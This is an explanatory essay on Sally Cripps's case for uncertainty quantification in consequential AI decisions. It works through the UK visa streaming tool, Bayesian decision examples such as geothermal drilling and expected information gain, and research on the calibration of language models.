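# Sally Cripps's argument that AI systems must quantify uncertainty in decisions

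## What Cripps argues and the visa case she uses

Sally Cripps is a Bayesian statistician, who expresses beliefs as probabilities and revises them as data arrive. She is Director, Technology at the Human Technology Institute of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). According to UTS, she joined from Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national science agency, where she was a research director. She argues that an AI system that makes or informs consequential decisions should quantify the uncertainty in its output and help people work out what causes what. She calls ignoring uncertainty in such decisions "irresponsible".

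Cripps made the argument in four pieces between 2022 and 2024. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte (2022), in the article *Uncertainty*, applied it to environmental decisions such as where to drill for geothermal energy. Cripps (2023) extended it to AI in a lecture with the same full title. That year Cripps, Fischer and colleagues also made the argument for general readers in the online magazine The Conversation. Cripps (2024), in *Artificial and human intelligence for scientific discovery*, discussed AI in research. All four pieces predate the AI systems of 2026, and when she discusses a particular product, usually ChatGPT, she means the version of that time.

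### The visa algorithm

Her main example of the failure is a tool that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used to sort visa applications. As Cripps tells it in the lecture, a model used facts about each applicant, including past breaches of immigration rules, to predict whether they were low, medium or high risk. High-risk applicants did not get a visa. In the next round, the people running the model counted an earlier prediction of high risk as a recorded breach, so a prediction alone could give an applicant a record of breaking the rules.

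To show the effect, Cripps borrows an example from an interactive explainer by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. Nickels (2022) notes in *The “Black box” of algorithms and automated decision-making* that the explainer also covers Robodebt, an Australian welfare-debt scheme. The ABC imagined 200 people applying for visas in 2015, half from a country called Red and half from a country called Blue. Past breach rates were 33% for Red and 26% for Blue. In its first round, the model refused similar shares, 34% of Red applicants and 23% of Blue. By 2017, after its predictions had been fed back into the data as breaches, it refused 43% of Red applicants and 20% of Blue. The gap between the countries had grown from 11 percentage points to 23, although nobody in the example had behaved any differently. Cripps adds that if the loop ran forever, the model would refuse all Red applicants.

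The ABC made these numbers up to show the mechanism. Cripps says she doesn't know which model the Home Office used, because the department had not made it public. She gives an example of one it could have used, a standard regression that turns an applicant's attributes into probabilities for the three risk categories.

*An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023), a report by the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, describes a less automatic system. The Home Office introduced its "Streaming Tool" in 2015. The tool used data on visa risk, including nationality, to rate each application red, amber or green, and a human official then made the decision with that rating in view. A 2017 inspection warned that the rating might become "a de facto decision-making tool". The inspectors also worried that the Home Office's checks did not allow for confirmation bias,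 the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes.

If the real system had a feedback loop, it ran through those officials. Foxglove, which campaigns on digital rights, and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) alleged such a loop when they took the Home Office to court. According to the BBC's *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions*, they said the Home Office used past decision rates to choose which nationalities went on a list of suspect ones, and the tool rated applicants of those nationalities red. In their account, officials scrutinised red applications harder and refused more of them, and the refusals then reinforced the list. Chai Patel of JCWI called the bias "self-amplifying" in a passage in EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist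 visa algorithm* likened the fault to loops that researchers had found in predictive policing in the United States.

No court ruled on the claims about the tool. The claimants argued that it was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law. On 3 August 2020, government lawyers replied that the Home Office would stop using the tool pending a redesign, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). The department told reporters that it did not accept the allegations. Citing the litigation, it gave no public answer about the loop, so the evidence for the loop comes from the claimants.

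### Testing the diagnosis

Cripps argues that the system went wrong because the Home Office ignored uncertainty and treated a guess as a fact. This is correct for the system as she describes it, but the fault goes beyond a missing margin of error.

Suppose *D* stands for everything already on file about an applicant, θ for the applicant's true risk, and ŷ for the model's prediction, which a computer works out from *D*. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when data arrive, gives

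P(θ | D, ŷ) = P(θ | D) × P(ŷ | θ, D) / P(ŷ | D).

Once *D* is fixed, so is ŷ. The prediction is the same whether the applicant is risky or harmless, so both terms of the fraction equal 1 and cancel, and learning the prediction leaves the probability unchanged. A model's own output contains no new evidence about the person, so a correct update gives it no weight. Cripps similarly argues that synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model, contain only the information in the model, and the model may be wrong.

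Attaching an accurate probability to the prediction would not have fixed the system if the prediction was still fed back in. An applicant with a clean record and a 34% predicted risk would enter the next round counted as having about a third of a breach, and their score would still rise although no breach had occurred. The system needed to leave the prediction out. Cripps's remedy does this if "quantifying uncertainty" means carrying out the whole Bayesian calculation, including accounting for where each number came from, rather than just printing an error bar beside the output.

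The campaigners' version is harder to judge, because a refusal by an official doesn't come from the model alone. The official has read the file and perhaps checked documents, so the refusal may carry some real information. The red rating also influences the refusal, and a correct update would have to separate that influence from the official's own evidence. A refusal also isn't an observed breach, because someone whom the Home Office turns away never makes the trip. Nobody finds out whether they would have left on time, so the system loses the one kind of data that could show the rating to be wrong.

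A correct update would also not remove bias in the original records. Suppose people from Red and Blue break the rules equally often, at 26%, but officials check Red visitors more closely and so record breaches by 33% of them. A Bayesian model that treats these records as accurate will converge on 33% for Red, and more records of the same kind will narrow the uncertainty around that wrong number. JCWI alleged something similar when Patel told the BBC that the tool had turned practices such as immigration raids on particular nationalities into software. A statistician could model how the records came about, but somebody has to suspect the problem first. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte concede a general form of this point when they say that learning which of two models is more probable is of little use if both are badly wrong.

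JCWI's central complaint was that the tool discriminated by nationality by design. That complaint would stand even if every rating had come with an accurate statement of its uncertainty. The visa case is good evidence that reusing predictions as facts does harm, but weaker evidence that uncertainty was this tool's main problem.

### The claim and its limits

In the lecture Cripps gives three reasons why "accurately quantifying uncertainty" matters: good decisions depend on it, it shows scientists what they don't yet know, and the public will not trust institutions that hide how little they know. Cripps and colleagues add that a prediction from data can be very useful when the stakes are low, but when the stakes are higher, a decision-maker also needs to ask what is causing the outcome and how confident anyone can be about it. Their example is a government that wants every child to finish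 high school. It cannot tell from a forecast of which children will drop out what action would keep them in school, or when to take it.

Cripps objects to *point predictions*, single best guesses given with no indication of how likely they are to be wrong. The label "high risk" on a visa file is an example. Replacing the label with a number is only a first step, because the number must also be accurate. Statisticians usually test for *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities match what happens, so events given a 24% chance occur about 24% of the time. Calibration is only part of what Cripps's phrase "accurately quantify" requires. A model that gave every applicant from Blue a 26% risk would be perfectly calibrated if 26% of them broke the rules, but it would be useless for distinguishing one applicant from another.

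Cripps does not argue that every AI system must quantify uncertainty. Her lecture ends with two scenarios, and she calls only the second irresponsible.

| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Predict what will happen | Understand why it happens |
| Data | Plentiful | Sparse and uncertain |
| Decisions | Repeatable and reversible | Hard or impossible to reverse |
| Consequences | Short-lived | Long-term, with an ambiguous future |
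| Who pays for errors | The developers of the algorithm | The people it targets |
| Her examples | Supermarket pricing, online advertising, image analysis | Visas, government interventions, geothermal drilling, culling wild horses in a national park |
| Result of ignoring uncertainty | Worse decisions, probably no catastrophe | Irresponsible AI |

The restriction makes her position much easier to defend. A supermarket that misjudges demand for soft drink loses a little money and can change its order the next day, so it would be odd to call its software irresponsible for giving only a best guess. In the second scenario, Cripps considers it irresponsible to state uncertainty inaccurately as well as to leave it out, so a developer can't satisfy her by adding an unchecked confidence score.

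Her examples fit the two columns less neatly than the table suggests. Before the pandemic the UK received about 2.5 million visit visa applications a year, by Neal's figures, so the Home Office had plenty of files and made the same kind of decision repeatedly, even if it knew little about how refused applicants would have behaved. The case belongs in the second column mainly because the applicant bears the consequences of a mistake and has little power to correct it. Image analysis fits the first column when it sorts holiday photographs, but when it looks for tumours in a scan, an error harms the patient. The technique is the same in both uses, which suggests that who bears the error and whether anyone can undo it matter more than the amount of data. Cripps does not say which features should decide a mixed case.

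### Regulation and extinction warnings

Cripps and colleagues accept that governments need to reform the law and write new rules for potentially dangerous AI systems. They think choosing a suitable kind of system in the first place is just as important.

Events after the Streaming Tool give this some support. The tool was dropped because of a legal challenge, after five years in which statistical arguments had not removed it. But the challenge alleged discrimination and irrationality, and the replacement did not provide what Cripps asks for. Neal reports that staff at first checked each applicant against four conditions: recent travel to, or residence in, certain countries; a trip costing no more than a tenth of annual income; two years in work, by the applicant or a sponsor; and a stay of under a month. Applicants who met three were "non-complex". The rest were "complex", and a more senior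 official decided their cases. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination. The list rested on a ministerial authorisation, and one had also been in force when the Streaming Tool was in use. Neal's inspectors later sampled 100 applications and found that the system had routed 96 correctly. This measured how well the Home Office followed its own sorting rules, but gave officials no estimate of how likely a "complex" applicant was to overstay.

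The article in The Conversation, published while prominent figures in AI were warning of human extinction, asked whether the debate had missed a more fundamental problem. In the 2024 paper, Cripps more bluntly calls AI "over-hyped" and rejects the ideas that it will lead to killer robots or cure all the planet's problems, though she adds that this is no reason for complacency about misuse. She describes the executives and professors who signed a public warning about extinction in May 2023, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, as "a very biased subset" of experts, since they were chosen for holding that view.

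Her point about sampling is fair, because a list of people who signed a statement can't show how common the opinion is among those who did not. The figure she cites against the statement is less secure. She says in a footnote that the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which polled authors at two leading machine learning conferences, found that only 5% of them said AI posed an existential risk. The 5% appears to be the median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction, not a share of respondents. In that case, at least half of them put the chance at 5% or more, whereas her reading implies that 95% of experts see no such risk. Her own rule for decisions weights each outcome by its probability and by how good or bad it would be, so a 5% chance of extinction would matter a great deal.

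## How stated uncertainty changes a decision

Cripps's argument rests on Bayesian decision theory, a procedure for choosing an action when an important fact is unknown. In the 2023 lecture, she draws it as a cycle in which a decision-maker starts with existing beliefs, collects data, uses a model to connect the data to the unknown fact, updates the beliefs and decides. They then start the next round with what they learned from the result. She thinks people need a formal procedure because, as the economist Herbert Simon argued, the human mind is small compared with the problems it has to solve.

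### The decision cycle

As in the visa calculation, θ (theta) stands for the unknown quantity. For a supermarket setting a price, it is how much customers will buy at that price. The *prior*, p(θ), gives the probability of each possible value of θ before new data arrive. The data are y. The *likelihood*, p(y | θ), is the probability of seeing those data if a particular value of θ were true (the vertical bar means "given"). Bayes' theorem combines these into the *posterior*, the updated probability of each value:

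p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

The term p(y) is the probability of the data averaged over every possible θ. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

The decision-maker then lists the available actions, A, and gives each a *utility*, u(d, θ), a number for how good it would be to take action d if θ were the truth. Cripps stresses that utility is subjective and depends on what the decision-maker wants. The best action, d*, is the one with the highest average utility:

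d* = the d in A that maximises ∫ u(d, θ) p(θ | y) dθ

The integral averages the utility over all values of θ, giving more weight to the more probable ones. If θ has only a few possible values, the integral becomes a sum. Using a point prediction puts all the weight on one value and leaves out what would happen if that value were wrong.

### Where to drill

Cripps works through a simplified case of a company looking for hot granite, a source of geothermal energy, four to five kilometres under the Cooper Basin in South Australia. Earlier geological data suggest that one site in 50 has it, so the prior is 0.02. The company analyses a core sample, which comes back positive with probability 0.95 if there is granite and 0.06 if there isn't. This sample is positive:

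P(positive) = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.98 = 0.0778

P(granite | positive) = 0.019 / 0.0778 ≈ 0.244

About three in four positives are false, although the test sounds very accurate. Sites without granite are 49 times as common as sites with it, so even a 6% error rate produces many false positives.

Drilling costs $100m and granite would bring in $700m, so the company either makes $600m or loses $100m. If it doesn't drill, it makes nothing. The average profit from drilling is

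0.244 × $600m − 0.756 × $100m ≈ $71m

Cripps rounds the probability to 0.24 and gets $68m. Either way, a company that wants the highest average profit should drill.

Cripps doesn't run the same case with a point prediction, but the result follows from her numbers. After the positive sample, the most likely answer is still "no granite", at about 76%. A company given only this answer would turn down a project worth about $71m on average. Drilling pays whenever the chance of granite is above 100/700, or 1/7, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

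An engineer could build the 1/7 threshold into the software and have it recommend drilling without showing a probability. This works as long as the engineer knows the costs and they stay the same. If drilling came to cost $200m, the threshold would rise to 2/7, or about 29%, and the company should no longer drill. The company could see this immediately from the 24% figure, but not from the old recommendation alone.

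The probability also has to be accurate, which is why calibration matters. Suppose that only 10% of the sites rated at 24% had granite. Drilling them would lose an average of $30m per site, even though the company had followed the procedure correctly. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that an action can be optimal in this sense even when the beliefs behind it match reality poorly. A fairly small mistake in the prior would change the decision here. If one site in 100 had granite, instead of one in 50, the same positive sample would mean a 13.8% chance, just below the threshold, and drilling would lose about $3.5m on average.

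The company doesn't need a margin of error on the 24% for this decision. If it thought the true chance was equally likely to be 14% or 34%, the average would still be 24% and the expected profit would be the same. The spread would matter if the company could collect more data before deciding.

The choice of utility also matters. Cripps uses profit to keep the example simple and says a real drilling decision should account for more than profit. Even a company that cares only about money might refuse to drill. If it has $150m and measures utility by the logarithm of its wealth, so that each doubling is equally valuable, it would want about a 41% chance of granite before risking $100m.

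### What a core sample is worth

The same calculation can show whether data are worth buying. The *value of information* is how much the expected outcome of a decision improves if the decision-maker gets the data first. Cripps explains that data have no value to a rational decision-maker if no possible finding would change what they do. *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (2025) traces this kind of analysis to work by Raiffa and Howard in the 1960s.

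Without a core sample, the company would not drill, because at a 2% chance of granite it would lose $86m on average. After a negative sample the chance falls to about 0.1%, so it still wouldn't drill. Only a positive result changes the decision. That happens 7.78% of the time and is then worth about $71m, so the sample is worth

0.0778 × $71m ≈ $5.5m

Cripps gets $5.3m from her rounded figures. She prices the sample at $10m, so it is a bad purchase even though it might change the decision. Once the company has paid, however, it cannot recover the $10m, so it should still drill if the result is positive.

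A perfect test would be worth 0.02 × $600m, or $12m, because it would find every granite site and never flag an empty one. Most of the gap between $12m and $5.5m comes from false positives. If the laboratory could cut their rate from 6% to below about 1.4%, the sample would be worth its price.

This reasoning also applies to quantifying uncertainty, which takes time and money. Before the core sample, the company would decide not to drill based on either the point prediction "no granite" or the full calculation, so the full calculation does not change the decision. It becomes useful when a plausible probability lies on the other side of the threshold from the best guess.

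### Choosing what to measure next

Cripps and colleagues extend the idea to a robot that has to learn what the Moon's surface looks like. Its designers give it a prior belief about the landscape and a level of confidence in that belief. The robot moves in the direction where it expects to learn most, records what its sensors detect, updates its belief and confidence, and chooses its next direction. Engineers first proposed robots of this kind more than 20 years ago.

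"Expects to learn most" has a precise meaning. *Entropy*, written H, measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. For a yes-or-no question it is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The *expected information gain* (EIG) of a measurement x is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the measurement:

EIG(x) = H[p(θ | D)] − E_y{ H[p(θ | D, x, y)] }

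Here D is the data so far, y is a possible result of the measurement, and E_y is the average over possible results, weighted by their probability. Lindley first proposed the measure in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). Cripps and Durrant-Whyte use an equivalent formula to choose where to sample next when looking for the shallowest hot granite.

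In the lecture, Cripps uses the measure to compare two pieces of evidence from a real trial, in which a jury acquitted someone who had tried to assassinate a world leader. The defence was insanity due to schizophrenia, which affects 1.5% of the population in her figures. A brain scan showed atrophy, which occurs in 30% of people with schizophrenia and 2% of others, and this raises the probability that the defendant had schizophrenia to 18.6%. The defendant also had a sibling with schizophrenia, which alone would raise the probability to 9.2%. Both pieces of evidence together raise it to about 60%, assuming they are independent once the diagnosis is known.

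To decide whether to collect the scan or the family history first, an investigator also has to consider the other possible results, such as a normal scan. The expected gain, calculated with natural logarithms, is about 0.0082 for the scan and 0.0016 for the family history, so the scan should come first. Cripps gives 0.0038 for the scan, which doesn't match her inputs, but the order is the same.

Reducing uncertainty isn't always the goal. Cripps shows a drone searching a city for pollution hotspots under three rules. Under the entropy rule it goes wherever the pollution level is most uncertain, and under a random rule it wanders. The third rule, the *upper confidence bound*, gives each place x a score:

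score(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

Here μ is the predicted pollution, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose one street has predicted pollution of 80 and uncertainty of 5, and another has predicted pollution of 30 and uncertainty of 20. The entropy rule sends the drone to the second street. The upper confidence bound sends it to the first if κ is 1 (85 against 50), but to the second if κ is 4 (100 against 110). In Cripps's demonstration, the drone using the upper confidence bound keeps returning to the two most polluted areas while still exploring around them.

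Morere, Marchant and Ramos (2017), in *Sequential Bayesian Optimisation as a POMDP for Environment Monitoring with UAVs*, adapted the rule for a drone that has to make an accurate map. They replaced the predicted level with how steeply it changes from place to place, because maps tend to be least accurate where the quantity varies quickly. A drone mapping all the pollution should therefore fly a different route from one looking for the worst of it, even if both have the same estimates and uncertainty.

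The core sample shows how far information gain can differ from the value of information. Before the sample, the company is fairly sure there is no granite, and the entropy is 0.14 bits. A negative result cuts this to 0.01 bits and doesn't change the decision. A positive result raises it to 0.80 bits, because the company now has much more reason to doubt its first guess, yet it makes drilling worthwhile. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, argue more generally that reducing uncertainty about a model's parameters doesn't necessarily improve the decision, since only some parameters affect it. They propose choosing experiments by their effect on the decision.

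Some mineral explorers plan their drilling in a similar way. *The future of AI in critical mineral exploration* (2025) describes choosing drill holes by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about a quantity such as the depth or extent of a deposit. It recommends drilling first to rule out competing geological explanations, and only then to measure the volume and grade of the ore.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can choose data well. They gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a type of cancer cell. The models could reveal the results of 16 past experiments one at a time. When the researchers trained a model to give calibrated probabilities and used it to calculate the expected information gain (EIG) of each option,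 the first experiment chosen yielded 0.155 bits. Models that picked an experiment directly, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, got at most 0.062 bits, and random choice got 0.023. The calibrated model did no better than the others when it picked directly, so its better probabilities helped only when the researchers used them to calculate EIG.

This supports Cripps's view that systems should do the calculation explicitly, although the practical advantage was smaller than it appears from those figures. Igoe and colleagues measured the gain in bits using the beliefs of one of their own trained models. When they instead measured the probability assigned to the correct answer, their method only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5.

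### Which uncertainty shrinks with more data

Cripps divides uncertainty into kinds because they call for different remedies. *Inherent uncertainty* would remain even with a perfect model, like the result of the next toss of a fair coin. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the numbers inside a model, such as the probability that a possibly bent coin lands heads. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about which model is right, for example whether each toss is really independent of the last. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte combine the three in one equation for the probability of a future event E:

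P(E | D) = Σ_M [ ∫ P(E | D, θ, M) p(θ | D, M) dθ ] p(M | D)

M stands for a model and θ for its parameters. The first term inside the integral is the probability of the event if both were known, so it carries the inherent uncertainty. The integral averages over the parameters, and the sum averages over the models, weighting each by its probability given the data. (They treat knowledge uncertainty, where no useful model exists, as a separate problem.)

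Cripps illustrates the first two kinds of uncertainty with a beachside café ordering soft drink for a day forecast to reach 26 degrees. She fits a straight line to past temperatures and sales, and gives a 95% *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the actual sales with 95% probability. The line's position is uncertain, and sales also vary for reasons other than temperature. With 100 observations, the line's position becomes much more certain, but sales still vary around it by about the same amount.

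Extra data may narrow a prediction only slightly. For this kind of line, the standard formula for the variance of a prediction at the average temperature is σ²(1 + 1/n), where σ² is the inherent variance and n is the number of days observed. Going from 10 days to 100 cuts the part due to uncertainty about the parameters, σ²/n, from 10% of the inherent variance to 1%, but if σ is known, the whole interval becomes only about 4% narrower. The café owner would know the effect of temperature far better but be almost as unsure how much to order.

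How much uncertainty counts as inherent depends on the model, so a different model can sometimes reduce it. Cripps lets the line curve by adding several transformations of temperature. The curve fits the data more closely and leaves less variation unexplained, but having more parameters to estimate adds uncertainty. In her example the two effects cancel out, which suggests that the straight line was good enough.

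Cripps's example of model uncertainty comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. In her account, researchers at Imperial College London had two models of how much each measure reduced the spread of the virus. In one, lockdowns accounted for most of the reduction, which implied that they had prevented about 3 million deaths. In the other, which used data on people's movements, social distancing had the largest effect. Both fitted the UK data about equally well, but the second fitted better across 13 countries. A government that saw only the first model could have received a careful range for every number in it without learning that another reasonable model gave a different main cause.

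The rule that parameter and model uncertainty shrink with more data also has an exception, which Young (2026) proves with a simple construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden switch is on or off with equal probability. In one region, every observation is a coin flip unrelated to the switch, and in a second region, every observation reveals the switch's position. A million observations from the first region reveal nothing about the second, but a single observation from the second would show whether the switch is on. This fits Cripps's claim that "it is valuable information, not big data that counts". The Home Office's data on refused applicants had a similar gap.

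### When the calculation goes wrong

These equations are easy to write down but can be very hard to compute. In the real Cooper Basin, researchers have gravity and magnetic readings from the surface and must work out which arrangements of rock could have produced them. *Efficiency and robustness in Monte Carlo sampling of 3-D geophysical inversions* (Scalzo, Kohn and colleagues, 2018), which Cripps co-wrote, describes a block 35 kilometres square and 12 kilometres deep with 101 parameters. No simple formula gives the posterior for such a model, so the researchers used a program that moves step by step through possible geologies and, if it runs long enough, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability.

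Cripps and Durrant-Whyte present one result from this study as a warning. Three versions of the program differed only in how they proposed the next step, so in theory they should have given identical answers. But they gave very different answers for the density of rock in the third layer, and the article concludes that some or all of the runs were too short.

The original study is a little more reassuring, because its three versions gave roughly similar results overall. The third layer was difficult because its density had two separate ranges of plausible values. One version settled fairly quickly and covered both ranges. Another moved between them but gave them different weights each time it ran. The last never reached the higher range and had still not settled on every parameter after more than 1,000 hours of computing time. Anyone who used only that version would have reported a narrow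 range and been far too confident in it. Scientists often check for this by comparing several runs, but all four runs of this version missed the higher range, so their agreement would have been misleading.

The answer also depended on assumptions that were hard to check against the data. When Scalzo and colleagues allowed for larger errors in the sensor readings, a bridge of granite appeared on the map. When they loosened the prior on the depths of the rock layers, the model no longer gave reliable information about where the granite was at 3.5 kilometres. They also tried smoothing the gravity and magnetic readings onto a regular grid. This produced 552 points for each, which held at most about 25 independent pieces of information. The program treated every point as independent, and its estimates showed less uncertainty than before, even though the smoothing had removed information.

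## The case against relying on deep learning and generative models

The model of the Cooper Basin granite had 101 parameters, most of which had a physical meaning, such as the density of a rock layer. Cripps's criticism of mainstream AI concerns neural networks, which can have billions of parameters with no such meaning. In deep learning, a computer adjusts these parameters until the network reproduces patterns in a large dataset. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks that learn from text.

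Cripps sorts AI methods into two overlapping classes. *Predictive AI* is designed mainly to make accurate predictions. It relies mostly on neural networks and doesn't separate cause from effect. *Causal AI* is designed mainly to separate the two, either by including a model of the world or by making experiments part of the algorithm.

### Fluency and accuracy

In the 2024 paper, Cripps writes that the objective of a language model is "fluency not accuracy". Her example comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2022 that a language model asked why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk may reply that the porcelain helps balance the milk's nutritional content. This answer sounds authoritative but is dangerously wrong. Cripps also quotes ChatGPT's description of itself as lacking "a true understanding of the text it generates", which she calls insightful. By her own argument,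 though, ChatGPT's description of itself is no better as evidence than the answer about porcelain, because the same process produced both.

Her description of the objective is partly right. In its main phase of training, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word in a passage. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a certain word follows a phrase 70% of the time, and the model gives it probability *q*. If there is only one alternative, the average penalty is

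−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

The penalty is smallest, at 0.61, when *q* is 0.7 and rises to 0.76 when *q* is 0.9, so training discourages overconfidence about words. But these are probabilities of what people write. If 70% of documents on a subject repeat a myth, a well-trained model will give the myth a probability of about 70%. Asking why porcelain is good in milk also assumes that it is, and text that follows such a question is often written on the same assumption.

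Well-calibrated probabilities over words can still produce well-calibrated confidence in answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked models each question 50 times, grouped the replies by meaning, and treated the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 such experiments, nearly all the base models (those that had only had the main phase of training), including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

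Their explanation is that a miscalibrated model is easy to improve. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, shifting probability away from the answers it rates most likely would lower its training penalty. Training should therefore remove the mismatch, as long as the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. On hard mathematics problems it usually can't, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on maths.

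The products that people use have also had post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant and often rewards answers that people prefer or that turn out correct. This tends to damage calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare six freely downloadable models before and after post-training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 2.7 points to the gap. The models' confidence in an answer was also 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how the researchers asked, when the answer was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's.

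Results for newer models vary widely. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence in almost all its answers and was right about 82% of the time. Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Two models beat the human tester. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

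Developers can train for calibration directly. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a model loses nothing by guessing with great confidence. Under a squared-error penalty, a model with a 60% chance of being right is penalized 0.24 on average if it states 60% confidence, and 0.38 if it states 98%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that adding a scoring rule of this general type to training improved both accuracy and calibration. However, calibration error often stayed high on unfamiliar kinds of question, and the models could still give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

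Few developers seem to prioritize calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Their finding is stronger evidence for Cripps's complaint about how companies build these systems than for the idea that a language model can't give accurate probabilities.

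### Uncertainty in billions of parameters

Cripps also has a more technical objection to neural networks. In the café example, one parameter was the number of extra drinks sold for each additional degree, so the owner could have a sensible prior belief about it. A single weight in a neural network has no such interpretation. Cripps says in the lecture that a prior over the weights mostly keeps the fitted curve from being too wiggly. ChatGPT had 175 billion parameters by her figure, and many different settings of such a network fit the data equally well. A calculation that explores the area around only one of these settings will understate the uncertainty.

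Some of this duplication is harmless. If a model predicts *y* = *abx*, then *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 give the same prediction as *a* = 1 and *b* = 6 for every *x*, so it doesn't matter which pair is right. Duplication is a problem when settings fit the data equally well but give different predictions elsewhere. Suppose *y* = *ax* + *bx*², and the only observation is *y* = 6 at *x* = 1. Both *a* = 6, *b* = 0 and *a* = 0, *b* = 6 fit perfectly, but at *x* = 2 the first predicts 12 and the second 24. Software that finds only one of these settings will miss this difference in predictions.

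A user can avoid the problem by checking a model's probabilities against a record of what happened, which works however many parameters the model has. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs such a test on questions about future events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too small a gap to show that they were really better (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20.03 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a second benchmark ("superforecasters" are people with outstanding forecasting records).

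These results are strong evidence that neural networks can produce useful probabilities. They apply to the best systems, but a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Checking from outside is of limited use in Cripps's examples because it needs outcomes, and the Home Office never saw how the people it refused would have behaved. It also describes groups of cases, whereas a visa officer decides about one person. In *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence*, Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can be accurate on average but still highly uncertain about particular individuals or groups. They call the statistical methods for measuring this "currently incomplete".

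Suppose a model gives 1,000 applicants a 20% risk of overstaying, and 200 of them do overstay. The model looks perfectly calibrated. But 900 of the applicants might belong to a group with a true rate of 18%, and the other 100 to a group with a rate of 38%. The 20% estimate would be slightly too high for the larger group and much too low for the smaller one. An analyst who suspects this can check the groups separately, but smaller groups give less evidence, and one applicant provides a single outcome at most. Any probability for an individual therefore depends on an assumption about which other people are similar enough to compare.

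A calibration check also reveals little about cases unlike those it covers. Cripps shows a picture that an image classifier correctly labelled as a pig, with probability 0.91. After someone added a small amount of noise, chosen to fool the system, the classifier labelled the picture an airliner. Good calibration on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this weakness.

### Association and cause

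Cripps and colleagues describe deep learning as finding associations in data, so a network may accurately predict which children will become obese without showing what would prevent obesity. To look for causes, Cripps uses *causal graphs*, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects.

Suppose that a family's socio-economic status affects the parents' body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height), which in turn affects the child's:

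status → parents' BMI → child's BMI

Status and the child's BMI will then be associated in the data, but the association will disappear among families where the parents have the same BMI. Adding the family's status to a predictive model that already includes the parents' BMI won't improve its predictions, so status can be left out, even though changing it might change the child's weight. Programs that learn causal graphs search for associations that disappear in this way.

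*Bayesian network modelling to identify on-ramps to childhood obesity* (Zhu, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), which Cripps co-wrote, applied the method to about 10,000 Australian children whose families researchers had visited every two years from 2004 to 2016. The study used about 25 factors, including income, schooling, diet, sleep and television. Even 20 factors allow around 2¹⁹⁰ graphs, too many to check one by one, so experts ruled out arrows that made no sense, and a program sampled graphs according to their posterior probability, much as the granite program sampled geologies.

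In all 12 datasets, at least 99.6% of the sampled graphs had a path from socio-economic status or parents' schooling, through the parents' BMI, to the child's BMI. By ages eight to nine, another path ran from electronic games through free-time activity to BMI, and each of its arrows appeared in about 99% of the graphs. Other arrows were much less certain, such as the one from the main carer's schooling to socio-economic status, which appeared in 49%. Cripps wants this kind of output because a health department can see which parts of the diagram are doubtful.

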